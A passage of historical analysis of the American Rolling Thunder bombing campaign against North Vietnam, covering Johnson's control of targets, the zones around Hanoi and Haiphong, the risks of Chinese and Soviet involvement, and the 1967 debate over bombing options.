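Parks thinks they refused the longer plan because Johnson was using the bombing to send signals and wanted to adapt it as he went. This is probably right, and it matches McNaughton's early argument for being able to stop or go on at any point. McNamara gave a more cautious reason, telling a House subcommittee in January 1966 that officials had carefully controlled the growth of the bombing to pursue a limited objective "without widening the conflict". With short packages, Johnson could limit the bombing by holding back the next one, whereas cancelling part of a twelve-week plan would have meant overruling the military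 in the middle of a campaign he had approved.

He often used this freedom. In November 1966 he withdrew permission for some raids near Hanoi to avoid disturbing the British Foreign Secretary's visit to Moscow. In September 1967 he called off a raid on the Phuc Yen airfield because the Romanian prime minister, a possible go-between, was in Hanoi.

Parks says short packages also made the bombers' routes easier to predict, which helped the North Vietnamese set up missile ambushes. Johnson could choose a target but not the day of the raid, because approved raids had to wait for the weather.

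The approval process went badly wrong in December 1966. Johnson had approved Rolling Thunder 52 on 11 November, with twelve targets close to Hanoi and Haiphong. Clouds delayed the attacks until late November and early December, when American and Polish diplomats were trying to arrange talks with the North Vietnamese in Warsaw. Nobody in Washington had meant the raids near Hanoi to coincide with this effort. The Poles protested about raids there on 2 and 4 December. More followed on 13 and 14 December, and the next day the Poles reported that Hanoi wanted to end the contacts. Cosmas thinks it equally possible that the Polish go-between had misled Hanoi about the American terms, in which case the raids may only have given Hanoi an excuse to withdraw.

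### Fixed targets and armed reconnaissance

The Tuesday lunch dealt mainly with fixed targets, the named installations that Washington approved one by one. Most of the bombing was armed reconnaissance, in which pilots looked for trucks, trains and boats and attacked what they found. Washington set the search area and the number of sorties, but did not choose the individual targets. In February 1966, for example, it allowed 300 sorties a day, almost all of them south of Hanoi.

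*The Air Wars in Vietnam* reports that only 1 per cent of the 81,000 sorties in 1966 were flown against fixed targets the Joint Chiefs had proposed. Parks gives a higher total of 106,000, with 1,000 flown against the 22 fixed targets the White House had authorised. The totals may differ because they include different kinds of sorties, but the share is about the same.

The weather was a major cause of this 1 per cent figure, along with Johnson's limits on what the military could attack. From September to April, monsoon clouds often hid the bridge or depot that a pilot had orders to bomb. He usually attacked traffic instead, so a planned strike on a fixed target became an interdiction sortie. When Wheeler explained in January 1966 why a railway to China was still open, he cited weather that had stopped 37 per cent of the previous month's planned sorties. The White House made the problem worse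 by insisting that pilots identify their targets by eye.

Fixed targets also needed comparatively few sorties, about 45 for each of the 22 on Parks's figures. At that rate, one round of strikes on all 94 of the Joint Chiefs' original targets would have used about 4,300 sorties, or 4 per cent of Parks's total for the year. Repeat attacks would have raised the share, but it could have stayed small even if Johnson had approved every target. Johnson's approval of only 22 fixed targets in a year is therefore better evidence of restraint than the small share of sorties flown against them.

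Two-thirds of the strikes fell in the two southernmost bombing zones. McNamara defended this emphasis by arguing that it made no physical difference whether bombers destroyed a rifle on its way into North Vietnam, on its way out, or in Laos. Civilian officials were themselves divided on this. Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, thought fewer supplies reached the southern zones largely because of the attacks farther north. If those attacks stopped, he argued, the flow would rise by more than extra bombing in the south could offset.

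### How much did Johnson control?

The foreword to Van Staaveren's official history *Gradual Failure* (2002) says that the Air Force had never "operated with so many restraints and to so little effect" as in the first two years of Rolling Thunder. The best-known example of these restraints is Johnson choosing targets over lunch with no military officer present.

Wheeler attended the lunches only occasionally until October 1967, when he became a regular guest after Senate hearings had aired the military's complaints about the bombing. Parks puts his attendance at an average of three lunches a quarter over the whole campaign, so the figure for the early years was probably lower. McNamara usually spoke for the Joint Chiefs in their absence, and by late 1966 he was arguing against much of what they wanted.

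But Wheeler could also reach Johnson in other ways. On 17 February 1967 he urged the president in person to attack the electricity network, and six days later Johnson approved the four power plants. By then McNamara's influence on Vietnam policy was declining. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* dates the decline to the failure of the bombing pause that ended in January 1966, after which Johnson began to overrule him.

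Johnson also approved much of what reached him in 1967. In April he accepted every target the Joint Chiefs requested for Rolling Thunder 55 except the Hanoi power plant. In August the military's own Joint Staff cut a list of Sharp's targets near the Chinese border to ten, and Johnson approved all ten. Cosmas thinks Johnson regularly gave the Joint Chiefs part of what they asked for, but never all of it, so that they would stay loyal and not make their objections public.

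Commanders added restrictions of their own, often to improve the chances of their next request. After aircraft attacked power plants on two successive days in early 1967, Wheeler asked Sharp to space out such raids because he feared that accusations of escalation would delay permission for others. Parks says that field commanders turned an instruction to avoid targets in populated areas into a flat ban. When Johnson finally allowed a strike on the Hanoi power plant in May, the Joint Chiefs, according to Cosmas, specified two aircraft armed with the Walleye, a new guided bomb, even though Sharp doubted that the weapon was reliable.

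Parks mainly criticises the civilians for applying the wrong standard. The law of war forbids attacks that cause excessive civilian casualties, but Johnson's advisers tried to minimise casualties, target by target, and in the end favoured targets where they expected hardly any. Parks makes a convincing case that the law did not require this. He also claims that the campaign would "undoubtedly" have ended well for the United States if they had taken legal advice and followed it. That claim is much too strong, because even if bombing a power station was lawful, Hanoi might still value South Vietnam more than the power station.

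The president had good reasons to keep some control. China had sent tens of thousands of air-defence troops and engineers to North Vietnam, and American bombs could easily kill them. On 29 June 1967, soon after the Arab-Israeli war had strained relations with Moscow, Navy pilots attacking a gun site at Haiphong accidentally bombed a Soviet ship. In August American aircraft twice strayed into Chinese airspace. An admiral in Hawaii could judge how to destroy a bridge, but he was in no position to decide how much risk of war with China or the Soviet Union to accept in doing so. These risks justified White House control over the choice of target and the timing. Control over how experienced the pilots had to be is harder to justify this way, although the White House did have a reason to want accurate bombing near cities.

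### Route packages and the sortie race

The armed services created other problems themselves. In November 1965 Sharp, at the Navy's request, divided North Vietnam into six areas called route packages, which he planned to assign to the Air Force or the Navy for two weeks at a time. In April 1966 he made the division permanent. The sixth area, which included Hanoi and Haiphong, was split in two, so there were seven zones, four for the Navy and three for the Air Force.

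Clodfelter says neither service could attack targets in the other's zones without permission, which the other service rarely gave. General Joseph Moore, who commanded the Air Force's aircraft in South Vietnam, had disliked the arrangement from the start. He thought a single air commander could have combined the strengths of the two services' aircraft.

The zones also made it easy for the services to compete by counting sorties. A high count often helped an officer win promotion, much as a high body count did on the ground in the South. When bombs ran short in 1966, both services kept up their numbers by sending out aircraft with less than a full load, so more crews had to face the guns to drop the same weight of bombs. One Navy pilot attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge, among the most heavily defended targets in the country, with no bombs and orders to fire at it with his 20-millimetre cannon.

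## What was off limits, and why?

Most of the targets the air chiefs considered important lay in the north-east, in the route package that contained Hanoi, Haiphong and the main railway to China. Johnson kept American aircraft out of much of this area for most of the campaign. The limits usually shown on maps, two circles around each city and a strip along the Chinese border, took almost two years to develop.

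### From lines to circles

At first Washington told pilots how far north they could go. The northern limit for armed reconnaissance reached the 20th parallel at the beginning of April 1965, according to *To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson, 2000), an official Air Force history. By September it had moved only half a degree (30 nautical miles) farther. A second line, running north to south, let pilots search the north-west of the country as long as they stayed at least 30 nautical miles from China. Together the lines closed off the north-east until the spring of 1966, when Johnson opened some roads and railways there.

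In July 1966 he opened the whole country to armed reconnaissance except for three restricted areas: a circle around Hanoi with a radius of 30 nautical miles (about 56 kilometres), a circle around Haiphong with a radius of 10 nautical miles, and a strip along the Chinese border. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* gives the Hanoi radius as 48 kilometres, apparently treating the figure as ordinary miles. Pilots could still search some roads inside the Hanoi circle, including a stretch only twelve miles from the city centre.

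Johnson added the inner circle at Hanoi, the prohibited zone, after the raids of 13 and 14 December 1966, when the Poles reported that Hanoi wanted to end the Warsaw contacts. He offered to stop bombing within 10 nautical miles of the centre of Hanoi if the communists would stop attacking within 10 miles of the centre of Saigon. North Vietnam did not respond, but he imposed the limit anyway. Haiphong's inner circle came later. Parks describes the inner and outer circles together without dating them, which could suggest that both were part of the original design.

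| Area | Size in nautical miles | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi restricted zone | 30 from the centre | July 1966 | White House approval for fixed targets, with limited permission to strike again |
| Hanoi prohibited zone | 10 from the centre | December 1966 | Approval harder to get, no permission to strike again, no strike aircraft overhead |
| Haiphong restricted zone | 10 from the centre | July 1966 | White House approval for fixed targets, with limited permission to strike again |
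| Haiphong prohibited zone | 4 from the centre | After December 1966 | Approval harder to get, no permission to strike again |
| Chinese border strip | 30 deep west of 106° east, 25 deep east of it | July 1966, with an earlier limit in the north-west | Johnson's personal approval |

The restricted and prohibited zones had more exceptions than their names suggest. By the end of 1966, pilots in the restricted zone around Hanoi could attack missile sites, fuel stores, railway traffic and any target Johnson had previously approved, unless he had withdrawn that approval. Over the following year, he also approved some raids inside the prohibited zone.

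### Ports, airfields and dikes

Some targets were off limits because of what they were, most importantly the port of Haiphong, which Johnson would not let the Navy bomb or mine. About a third of North Vietnam's imports came down the north-eastern railway from China, and most of the rest came through Haiphong. General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force in Saigon from 1966, thought the Americans had to close both routes, because North Vietnam imported almost all its military supplies.

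It is uncertain how much Johnson gave up by sparing the port. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* cites a Defense Department estimate from February 1967 that an unrestrained air offensive, with the harbours mined, would cut North Vietnam's import capacity from 17,200 tons a day to 7,200. Actual imports averaged 5,700 tons a day. If the estimate was right, North Vietnam could have kept importing as much as before, though probably with more trouble.

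Washington spared the main fighter bases because bombs might kill Soviet or Chinese advisers there, and because the North Vietnamese might move their MiG fighters to bases in China, which the US Air Force would then want to bomb. Parks notes that Phuc Yen, the principal base, had its own 10-mile protected circle from July 1965 until October 1967. The airfields farther south had no such protection. American aircraft put Vinh and Dong Hoi out of action to keep North Vietnamese aircraft from using them to attack South Vietnam.

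Gia Lam, Hanoi's airport, remained exempt throughout. *Rolling Thunder* (2005), an article from the Air & Space Forces Association, quotes Momyer's explanation that Washington wanted to give safe access to transport aircraft from China, the Soviet Union and the International Control Commission, which monitored the Geneva accords. North Vietnamese fighters used the airport too. An exemption could also protect nearby targets. For a time, Washington barred strikes on the Ha Gia and Can Thon fuel depots because they were close to the fighter bases at Phuc Yen and Kep.

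Dams, locks, hydroelectric plants and fishing boats were exempt from bombing, as were the dikes that protected the rice fields of the Red River Delta. Colonel Robert Ginsburgh, the Joint Chiefs' liaison officer in Rostow's office, believed that bombing the dikes was the best way to hurt the rice economy. He had read that attacks on irrigation dams helped bring about the ceasefire in Korea. Neither Rostow nor Johnson would consider bombing the dikes, and the Air Force chief of staff, General John McConnell, doubted that bombs could breach such large earth banks.

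The military accepted some of these limits but disputed how far they should extend. The Joint Chiefs' list of 94 targets left out political targets and those in populated areas. In January 1967 Sharp asked to destroy the military and industrial base around Hanoi and Haiphong, but according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, even that proposal omitted the power plant in the centre of Hanoi.

### Negative objectives

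Mark Clodfelter, who wrote *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, has called the aims behind these limits "negative objectives", meaning aims that a government can achieve only by holding back its military power. Johnson's positive objective was an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, which he hoped bombing would help bring about. But more bombing put all his negative objectives at risk. He wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war, hold on to his Western allies, avoid looking like a bully to poorer countries, and keep Congress and the public focused on the Great Society, his programme of social reform.

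It is hard to verify that a negative objective has been met. A photograph can show whether a bridge has fallen, but if China stays out of the war, American restraint may be the reason, or Beijing may never have meant to enter. A single limit could also serve several negative objectives at once. Even if an adviser persuaded Johnson that bombing Hanoi would not provoke China, Johnson still had to consider the civilians, the Soviet embassy and the allies.

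### How real was the danger from China?

When China entered the Korean War in 1950, Johnson was a first-term senator and Dean Rusk was the State Department official responsible for the region. Both had seen what could happen when Americans misjudged China. But Korea was better evidence against invading North Vietnam than against bombing it. Truman had allowed air raids on North Korean cities from the early weeks of the war, but China intervened in force only after American troops had moved into North Korea.

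China also warned the United States in 1965 about the risk of a wider war. In April, Premier Zhou Enlai asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to tell Johnson that China would not start a war with the United States but was ready for one, and that if the Americans bombed China, the war would have no boundaries. Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit to Washington, so at the end of May the Chinese sent a similar message through a British diplomat.

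Estimates of how many Chinese served in North Vietnam vary widely. In their official 1968 account, *Report on the War in Vietnam*, Sharp and Westmoreland estimated that 40,000 Chinese were working on roads, railways and other repairs in 1966 and 50,000 by early 1968, and they believed that others were serving in anti-aircraft units. These figures now look much too low. Thompson puts the number of labourers and air-defence troops above 100,000 early in the campaign. The historians Chen Jian and Qiang Zhai, using Chinese sources, give a peak of about 170,000 in 1967.

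Their research suggests the danger was real but depended mainly on what the Americans did on the ground. Beijing had promised Hanoi troops if the United States invaded the North, and Zhai thinks an invasion would have carried a real risk of war with China. China was more cautious about the air war, and in July 1965 it declined to send pilots to defend North Vietnam. More than a thousand Chinese troops later died there, but Beijing did not openly enter the war.

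On this evidence, Johnson was right to rule out an invasion and to keep his pilots away from the border. A jet flying at 480 knots crosses 25 nautical miles in about three minutes, so the strip left little margin for error. The danger from China is a weaker reason for the restricted circles around Hanoi. But Johnson could not have known in 1965 what China was promising in private, and an attack that seemed likely to bring down the government in Hanoi might have changed Beijing's plans.

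Thompson says it is conceivable that the Americans could have exploited North Vietnam's fear of Chinese domination. If the government had needed a huge Chinese army to survive, it might have preferred to postpone its conquest of the South. But testing this would have been reckless, because the Americans would have had to bring Chinese intervention closer.

### Soviet ships, civilians and opinion

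The danger with the Soviet Union was more that American bombing might accidentally kill Soviet citizens, since Soviet ships unloaded at Haiphong and Soviet crews operated some of the first missile batteries. This is a good argument for sparing the docks, especially since American pilots hit a Soviet ship by mistake in 1967 even with the limits in force. Despite the limits, the bombing prompted both Moscow and Beijing, which were competing for influence in North Vietnam, to send it more weapons and economic aid.

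The risk to civilians is the best argument for the circles around the cities, because the bombing was inaccurate. Thompson reports that when F-105s, the Air Force's main fighter-bombers, attacked through heavy gunfire, only about half their bombs were likely to fall within 500 feet of the aiming point. If twelve aircraft dropped six bombs each, about 36 bombs would land farther away than that. Pilots also misidentified targets. In December 1966, some pilots sent to bomb the Yen Vien railway yard instead attacked the Gia Lam yard, which was half as far from the centre of Hanoi.

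That month's damage in Hanoi quickly became a diplomatic problem. North Vietnam let Harrison Salisbury of the *New York Times* into the country, and he described wrecked homes and a damaged school. After his reports began to appear, the British government called for immediate talks on ending the fighting. Allied opinion therefore constrained the bombing, though Johnson had imposed the inner circle around Hanoi before Salisbury arrived.

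American opinion was more tolerant. In a Harris survey of February 1967, 67 per cent favoured bombing the North, while 85 per cent agreed that the bombing was killing innocent civilians. The Great Society also explains little about the circles. It gave Johnson a reason to avoid a dramatic opening in early 1965, when he still hoped to keep the war out of the news. But by that December the United States had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam, and he could no longer hide the scale of the war from Congress by sparing Hanoi.

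### The missile sites of 1965

On 5 April 1965, American reconnaissance found the first site being prepared in North Vietnam for the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. More sites followed within twenty miles of Hanoi. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb them, but McNamara refused on John McNaughton's advice. McNaughton had written that leaving the sites alone would be "a signal to North Vietnam not to use them". He told General Moore, the air commander in Saigon, that the missiles were only a Russian political gesture to appease Hanoi.

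When Johnson raised the idea of attacking the missile sites in May, McNamara replied that B-52 heavy bombers would have to destroy the airfields first. That was a much bigger step, and Johnson lost interest. The missiles posed little immediate threat because American aircraft were not bombing Hanoi. Some officials could even suppose that North Vietnam had built the ring of sites as a signal of its own, to warn the Americans away from the city.

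North Vietnam could read McNaughton's signal, an untouched missile site, as an invitation to show equal restraint or as evidence that Washington was afraid to attack. In either case, its crews had time to finish the site. The United States had not said what it would do if the crews fired, so North Vietnam had little reason to see the restraint as part of a bargain.

On 24 July a Soviet missile crew shot down an American F-4 fighter about forty miles west of Hanoi. The missile came from one of two newer sites, numbers six and seven, thirty miles west of the city and outside the original five. At the White House two days later, General Wheeler asked to attack all the sites, or at least these two. None of the civilians present wanted to attack the sites closer to Hanoi. George Ball, who opposed deepening American involvement in the war, agreed that sites six and seven would have to be attacked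 if they were the start of an outer ring. Rusk thought killing Soviet personnel would be risky but might also be a useful warning.

Johnson approved an attack on the two sites. On 27 July, fifty-four F-105s flew in below 500 feet, as Washington had instructed, to stay too low for the missiles to hit them. They found a dummy missile surrounded by guns. The guns shot down four aircraft, and two more collided on the way home when one pilot tried to inspect the damage to the other's plane. The losses were the heaviest of any raid in the war so far.

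The raid did not remove the limits on attacking missiles. According to Parks, pilots were generally permitted to hit sites that were firing at American aircraft, but only south of the 20th parallel, well away from Hanoi. At other times they needed photographs to prove that a site was occupied, though a missile unit could move its launchers to another site within hours. By the end of 1965 the Americans had identified more than sixty sites around Hanoi and Haiphong. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, Navy pilots once found 111 missiles on railway wagons near Hanoi but had to leave them alone. One pilot complained that they then had to face each missile separately.

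During Rolling Thunder the defenders fired almost 5,000 missiles but brought down only 101 aircraft with them, or about one for every fifty missiles. Anti-aircraft guns caused about 68 per cent of American losses. But the missiles contributed to some of those losses too, because pilots often dived into range of the guns to escape them.

### What a protected battery could cover

Momyer worked out the cost of protecting the centre of Hanoi. The SA-2 had an effective range of 17 nautical miles. A battery on the edge of the prohibited zone, 10 nautical miles from the city centre, could therefore hit an aircraft as far out as

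10 + 17 = 27 nautical miles.

Momyer added that most targets connected with supplying the war in the South lay within 30 miles of Hanoi. A pilot with permission to bomb a target 25 miles from Hanoi could come under fire from a battery inside the inner circle and not be allowed to attack it.

A battery on the western edge of the inner circle could reach 27 miles west of the city centre but only 7 miles east of it. Four batteries spaced evenly around that edge would cover every direction out to at least 22 miles, and so more than half the area of the restricted zone. This simplified calculation ignores hills, jamming and a pilot's ability to dodge, but it shows how a few protected batteries could endanger aircraft far beyond the protected ground.

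The inner circle around Hanoi made this problem worse. Pilots had been gaining freedom to attack missile sites around the city until December 1966, when Johnson made the closest sites much safer from attack, hoping to revive talks that had already broken down.

### Who else could see the limits?

Johnson needed Beijing and Moscow to notice where he was not bombing, because a limit they could not detect would not reassure them. But North Vietnam could see the same pattern and used the protected areas as shelter. Momyer said the North Vietnamese put missile sites inside these areas whenever possible. Guns near the Haiphong docks were safer because Soviet ships were moored nearby.

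The North Vietnamese could take advantage of the American rules without seeing them. *Bombs Nearer to Hanoi* (1966), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, states that pilots inside the 30-mile circle that summer could attack only specified kinds of target, such as bridges and fuel stores. According to its sources, people in Hanoi increasingly believed that American aircraft would leave truck convoys near the city alone, and the area filled with transport vehicles. Washington then eased the rules so that pilots could attack them.

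Moving the boundary this way removed a shelter, but doing it often would have made the limits less reassuring to China and the Soviet Union. Johnson could instead have protected an area but let pilots attack any weapon that fired from it, as he partly did in the outer circle at Hanoi. Closer to the centre, this would have been much harder with the bombs of 1966. The North Vietnamese also placed guns and missiles on or near dikes, hospitals and schools. Pilots who attacked these weapons risked killing civilians and giving Hanoi another story for the foreign press, but otherwise they had to fly through the fire.

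## How did the target list widen between 1965 and 1968?

Johnson gradually loosened the limits on bombing, and by the end of 1967 American aircraft had hit many of the targets he had once prohibited. Under graduated pressure, each new step was supposed to be a response to something North Vietnam had done. If Hanoi rejected an offer or sent more soldiers south, the United States would bomb something more valuable, and Hanoi was expected to see the connection.

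Hanoi refused American terms throughout, so its refusal alone can't explain when the target list widened. If the theory was guiding the bombing, new targets should have followed particular acts by Hanoi, soon enough for Hanoi to notice the connection.

The table lists the main steps. Most of the later dates come from *The Air War in North Vietnam* (2011), a two-volume part of the Pentagon Papers, dated here by the year it was declassified.

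| First attacks | Newly open to attack | Who pressed for it | Stated purpose | Also in Washington that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 1965 | A depot and a naval base near the 17th parallel | McGeorge Bundy, Taylor, the Joint Chiefs | A settlement on favourable terms | Johnson sent marines to guard the air base at Da Nang |
| April 1965 | Bridges, roads and railways up to the 20th parallel | Sharp, the Joint Chiefs | Slow the flow of men and supplies | Johnson let the marines go on the offensive and offered talks |
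| Summer 1965 | Targets up to 20°30′ north | The Joint Chiefs | Slow the flow of men and supplies | Johnson approved a large increase in ground troops (July) |
| 29 June 1966 | Main oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong | The Joint Chiefs, Sharp, Rostow, later McNamara | Cut infiltration | Officials waited for a Canadian envoy to return from Hanoi |
| 27 February to 10 March 1967 | Mining of southern rivers, then the Thai Nguyen steelworks | The Joint Chiefs | Raise the cost of the war and limit supplies | Johnson wrote to Ho Chi Minh (February) |
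| 20 April 1967 | Two power plants in Haiphong | The Joint Chiefs | Cut electricity to the port and military sites | The Joint Chiefs backed a request for 100,000 more troops |
| 24 April 1967 | Two MiG airfields | Sharp, the Joint Chiefs | Protect the other raids | Officials began a review of the whole war |
| 19 May 1967 | The power plant near the centre of Hanoi | The Joint Chiefs | Cut electricity to industry and military sites | McNamara urged Johnson to cut back the bombing |
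| 11 August 1967 | The Doumer Bridge in Hanoi | Sharp, the Joint Chiefs | Slow the movement of supplies | Senators held hearings on the bombing |
| 25 October 1967 | Phuc Yen airfield | Sharp, the Joint Chiefs | Destroy MiGs | The Joint Chiefs asked Johnson to lift all the restrictions |

### Levelling off in April 1965

On 29 March 1965, in their boldest attack of the spring, the Viet Cong bombed the American embassy in Saigon, killing Americans and Vietnamese. Sharp proposed a spectacular raid on the North in reply. Johnson turned him down, though this was an obvious time to hit something new if the bombing was meant to answer the other side's conduct.

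Johnson and his advisers met on 1 and 2 April and talked mostly about ground troops. McGeorge Bundy recommended gradually adding chokepoints on the supply routes to the target list, but otherwise changing the bombing little. He also wanted the marines in South Vietnam to be free to attack, and Johnson accepted both ideas. Rostow suggested knocking out the electricity grid to halt urban industry, and the bombers began attacking the grid two years later.

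McCone, the CIA director, supported sending troops into combat only alongside much heavier air strikes, so he thought the decisions on ground troops and bombing were inconsistent. According to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, he circulated this dissent on 2 April and repeated it in a memorandum to Johnson when he left office on 28 April. By then, participants at the Honolulu conference had agreed to keep the bombing at about its existing level.

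The CIA made a fuller version of this argument that summer. It doubted that the communists would change their strategy until they saw no early victory in the South and no hope of outlasting the Americans, while the North was also under "continuing and increasingly damaging punitive attack". McNamara ended a draft memorandum of 1 July with this assessment, but left it out of the version he gave Johnson on 20 July.

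If the CIA was right, Johnson had given up one condition just as he began to commit heavily to the other. But McCone's advice depended on knowing how much damage would be enough, and an intelligence estimate of 23 July suggested that it was a lot. According to the estimate, bombing the military targets around Hanoi and Haiphong was unlikely to persuade Hanoi to stop, and cutting the routes from China as well would not critically affect its determination. Adding the oil depots might eventually lead the Viet Cong to consider negotiating, but intelligence officers from the State Department and the Army disagreed even with that.

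McNamara changed his mind in a similar way, but on a larger scale. His draft of 1 July recommended mining Haiphong and destroying the bridges on the routes from China. After a week in Vietnam, he wanted to keep mining in reserve as a "severe reprisal" for a particularly damaging act. *The Air War in North Vietnam* suggests that he had learned Johnson would not accept anything so drastic, but notes that the documents are inconclusive.

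At the end of July, McNamara told Johnson in a memorandum that pressure on Hanoi came from "the credible threat of future destruction" and not from the current level of bombing, a view close to pure graduated pressure. But he expected the bombing to have little effect on negotiations while Hanoi thought it could win in the South. He wanted a programme that would influence Hanoi at the "unknown time" when a settlement began to look better than fighting on. That gave Washington a reason to keep bombing for as long as the ground war lasted, and individual steps no longer had to respond to any particular event.

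The bombing kept growing even while the policy was to hold it level. By the middle of 1965 pilots were striking ten or twelve targets a week from the Joint Chiefs' list, up from one or two at the start. Attack sorties rose from about 500 a week in mid-1965 to about 750 by December. The list grew from 94 targets to 236. Yet according to the CIA, the limits on bombing still protected almost 80 per cent of North Vietnam's modern industry and 75 per cent of its people. Most of the extra bombs fell on parts of the country the Americans were already bombing, so they gave little indication of whether Hanoi would be bombed next.

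The turn to interdiction helped keep the bombing in the southern panhandle, the narrow strip of North Vietnam below the 20th parallel, because officials could justify attacks on roads and bridges there more easily than attacks on factories near Hanoi. But interdiction also created a case for expansion. When supplies kept moving, the Joint Chiefs could argue that the bombers had not hit enough of the network, even if Hanoi had done nothing new.

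### A year of argument over oil

The Joint Chiefs asked to destroy North Vietnam's oil stores in July 1965, and American aircraft hit the main depots almost exactly a year later. McNamara rejected another request in September 1965 as a dangerous escalation. In November the Chiefs proposed a systematic campaign against oil storage and distribution, but McNamara wanted a bombing pause first, partly to prepare the American public for later escalation.

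Johnson's 37-day pause brought no concession from Hanoi. The Joint Chiefs wanted to resume with a sharp blow and mine the ports immediately. William Bundy wanted to restart at a low level and build up again before attacking major targets such as oil. The raids resumed on 31 January 1966 more or less where they had left off, with no spectacular strikes.

By late March McNamara had come to support bombing North Vietnam's oil depots, and he recommended striking seven of the nine that the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit. Johnson put off the decision because South Vietnam was in another political crisis, and the depots went unbombed for another three months.

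At the end of May, Johnson decided in favour of the attacks. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, urged him to reconsider. Then Rusk asked him to wait until Chester Ronning, a Canadian diplomat, had visited Hanoi. Ronning returned on 18 June, having found no sign that the North Vietnamese wanted talks. Sharp received orders to attack at first light on 24 June. Bad weather delayed the raid by a day, and the Joint Chiefs then cancelled it after a leak to the press. They reinstated the order on 28 June, and the bombers attacked the next morning.

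Hanoi's conduct played some part, because Ronning's failure removed a diplomatic reason for waiting. But Johnson had made up his mind before Ronning left. The North Vietnamese would have found it very hard to tell from the raid's date what they had done to prompt it.

In February 1966, American intelligence estimated that heavier bombing, including attacks on oil, would not stop Hanoi from supporting more fighting in the South that year. The CIA gave a similar warning in June. Rostow was more hopeful because he remembered what attacks on oil had done to Germany in the Second World War. The raids destroyed most of the large oil depots, but by September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency could find no evidence of a shortage.

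On 11 November, Johnson ordered the air war to level off but also approved the twelve targets near Hanoi and Haiphong that led to the disastrous raids of December.

### Power plants, factories and airfields

The steps of early 1967 look more like graduated pressure. In February Johnson wrote to Ho Chi Minh, offering to stop the bombing and the build-up of American troops once infiltration into the South had stopped. Ho replied on 15 February that the Americans must end the bombing unconditionally before any talks. About a week later Johnson approved mining rivers and estuaries south of the 20th parallel and attacking the Thai Nguyen steelworks and most of the remaining power plants.

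The second volume of *The Air War in North Vietnam* (2011) recounts that William Bundy visited Saigon in March and told Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's head of state, that Hanoi had shown in December and January that it was "negative for the time being". He said the United States was therefore proceeding with "somewhat increased pressures". This is good evidence that Johnson meant the new raids as an answer to a refusal.

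Bad weather then made the message less clear by delaying the raids. By 21 March, commanders had scheduled attacks on the Thai Nguyen complex 51 times and had carried out four. Johnson approved raids on the two Haiphong power plants on 22 March, after a conference on Guam with the South Vietnamese leaders, but clouds delayed them until 20 April. The North Vietnamese could see only the raids, so a decision Johnson had made in March looked to them like an escalation in late April.

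Johnson may not have expected the raids to change Hanoi's mind. On 21 February the Pentagon had sent the State Department an analysis of eight new kinds of target, none of which could seriously reduce the flow of supplies to the South. According to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, almost all his advisers agreed that no damage they were willing to inflict would destroy Hanoi's determination. In a letter to Senator Henry Jackson on 1 March, Johnson wrote that the bombing was meant to deny the enemy a sanctuary, penalize North Vietnam for violating the Geneva agreements, and limit infiltration or make it more burdensome. He could claim some success on all of these even if Hanoi never gave way.

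General Wheeler justified the attacks on the power system differently, telling Johnson on 5 May that the aim was to deprive factories and military sites of power, not to turn off the lights in the cities. Nine plants fed a single grid, mostly through a transformer station in Hanoi, so the North Vietnamese could send electricity from one place to another. Wheeler believed that after the raids on Haiphong, the Hanoi plant was supplying Haiphong with 3,000 kilowatts, about a tenth of what it needed.

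Damage to the other plants was worth less while the large Hanoi plant kept working, which was a reasonable military argument for bombing it. One raid could create the case for another in this way. Raids in the north-east also created a case for bombing airfields, because they exposed more American aircraft to MiGs. George Ball had warned Johnson in January 1966 that the bombing would generate its own pressure to escalate. A campaign that grew for these reasons would look much the same to Hanoi as one that grew because Hanoi had refused to negotiate.

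### Options A, B and C

On 19 May 1967, the day American aircraft first bombed the Hanoi power plant, McNamara gave Johnson a memorandum recommending that he move the bombing back south of the 20th parallel and send 30,000 more troops. Westmoreland had asked for 100,000 more troops soon and perhaps 200,000 in all. The Joint Chiefs supported Westmoreland and also wanted to mine the ports and attack every airfield.

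He had company. McGeorge Bundy, who had left the government, wrote to Johnson opposing any further escalation in the air. Even Rostow, who had pressed for the attacks on oil, now preferred to concentrate on the panhandle while keeping open the possibility of going north again. The Joint Chiefs objected so strongly to McNamara's memorandum that he asked them, the CIA and the civilian heads of the Navy and Air Force to compare different bombing plans. By 12 June, McNaughton had drafted a memorandum with three options:

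- Option A was a heavy attack on all transport around Hanoi and Haiphong. Aircraft would bomb steadily closer to the docks to drive foreign ships away, and would mine the harbour. The Joint Chiefs wanted this.
- Option B would put nearly all the effort into the panhandle, leaving perhaps 3 per cent of sorties for the Red River basin. McNamara, his deputy Cyrus Vance and the Secretary of the Navy supported it.
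- Option C would continue the current programme with refinements, sparing the ports and the inner circle around Hanoi. Harold Brown of the Air Force supported it with some changes to the targets.

The CIA did not recommend any of them. It judged that none would weaken Hanoi's determination or reduce supplies enough to affect the war in the South.

The Joint Chiefs had a coherent case for Option A. They argued that bombing railways and roads could achieve little while ships were still unloading at Haiphong, but would become worthwhile once the port was closed. They thought Option B would let the North Vietnamese travel safely as far south as the 20th parallel, release labour and railway wagons for other work, and look like a retreat. McNamara and Vance replied that Option A would cost many American lives and risk war with the Soviet Union and China. They expected it to leave Washington a few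 months later "more frustrated and with almost no choice but even further escalation".

McNamara preferred Option B, though he doubted that it would meaningfully limit what reached the South. He thought it would serve some military purpose, that fewer pilots would die and that negotiations would be easier. The Navy's analysts thought concentrating on the panhandle would be better than the current programme, but "by an uncertain increment over an undefinable base".

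Brown used arithmetic to support his case for keeping up the northern raids. Option B would move about 1,500 sorties from the north to the panhandle, raising the effort there by only 21 per cent. Let S be the effect that all the existing southern sorties had on the flow of supplies, and N the effect of the northern sorties that would stop. Even if each extra sortie in the south did as much good as the existing ones, the change would be worthwhile only if

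0.21 × S > N

The southern sorties would therefore have to achieve almost five times as much as the northern ones. Brown did not believe this, and expected the extra sorties to achieve less than the existing ones, because there were already enough aircraft to attack every target in the south.

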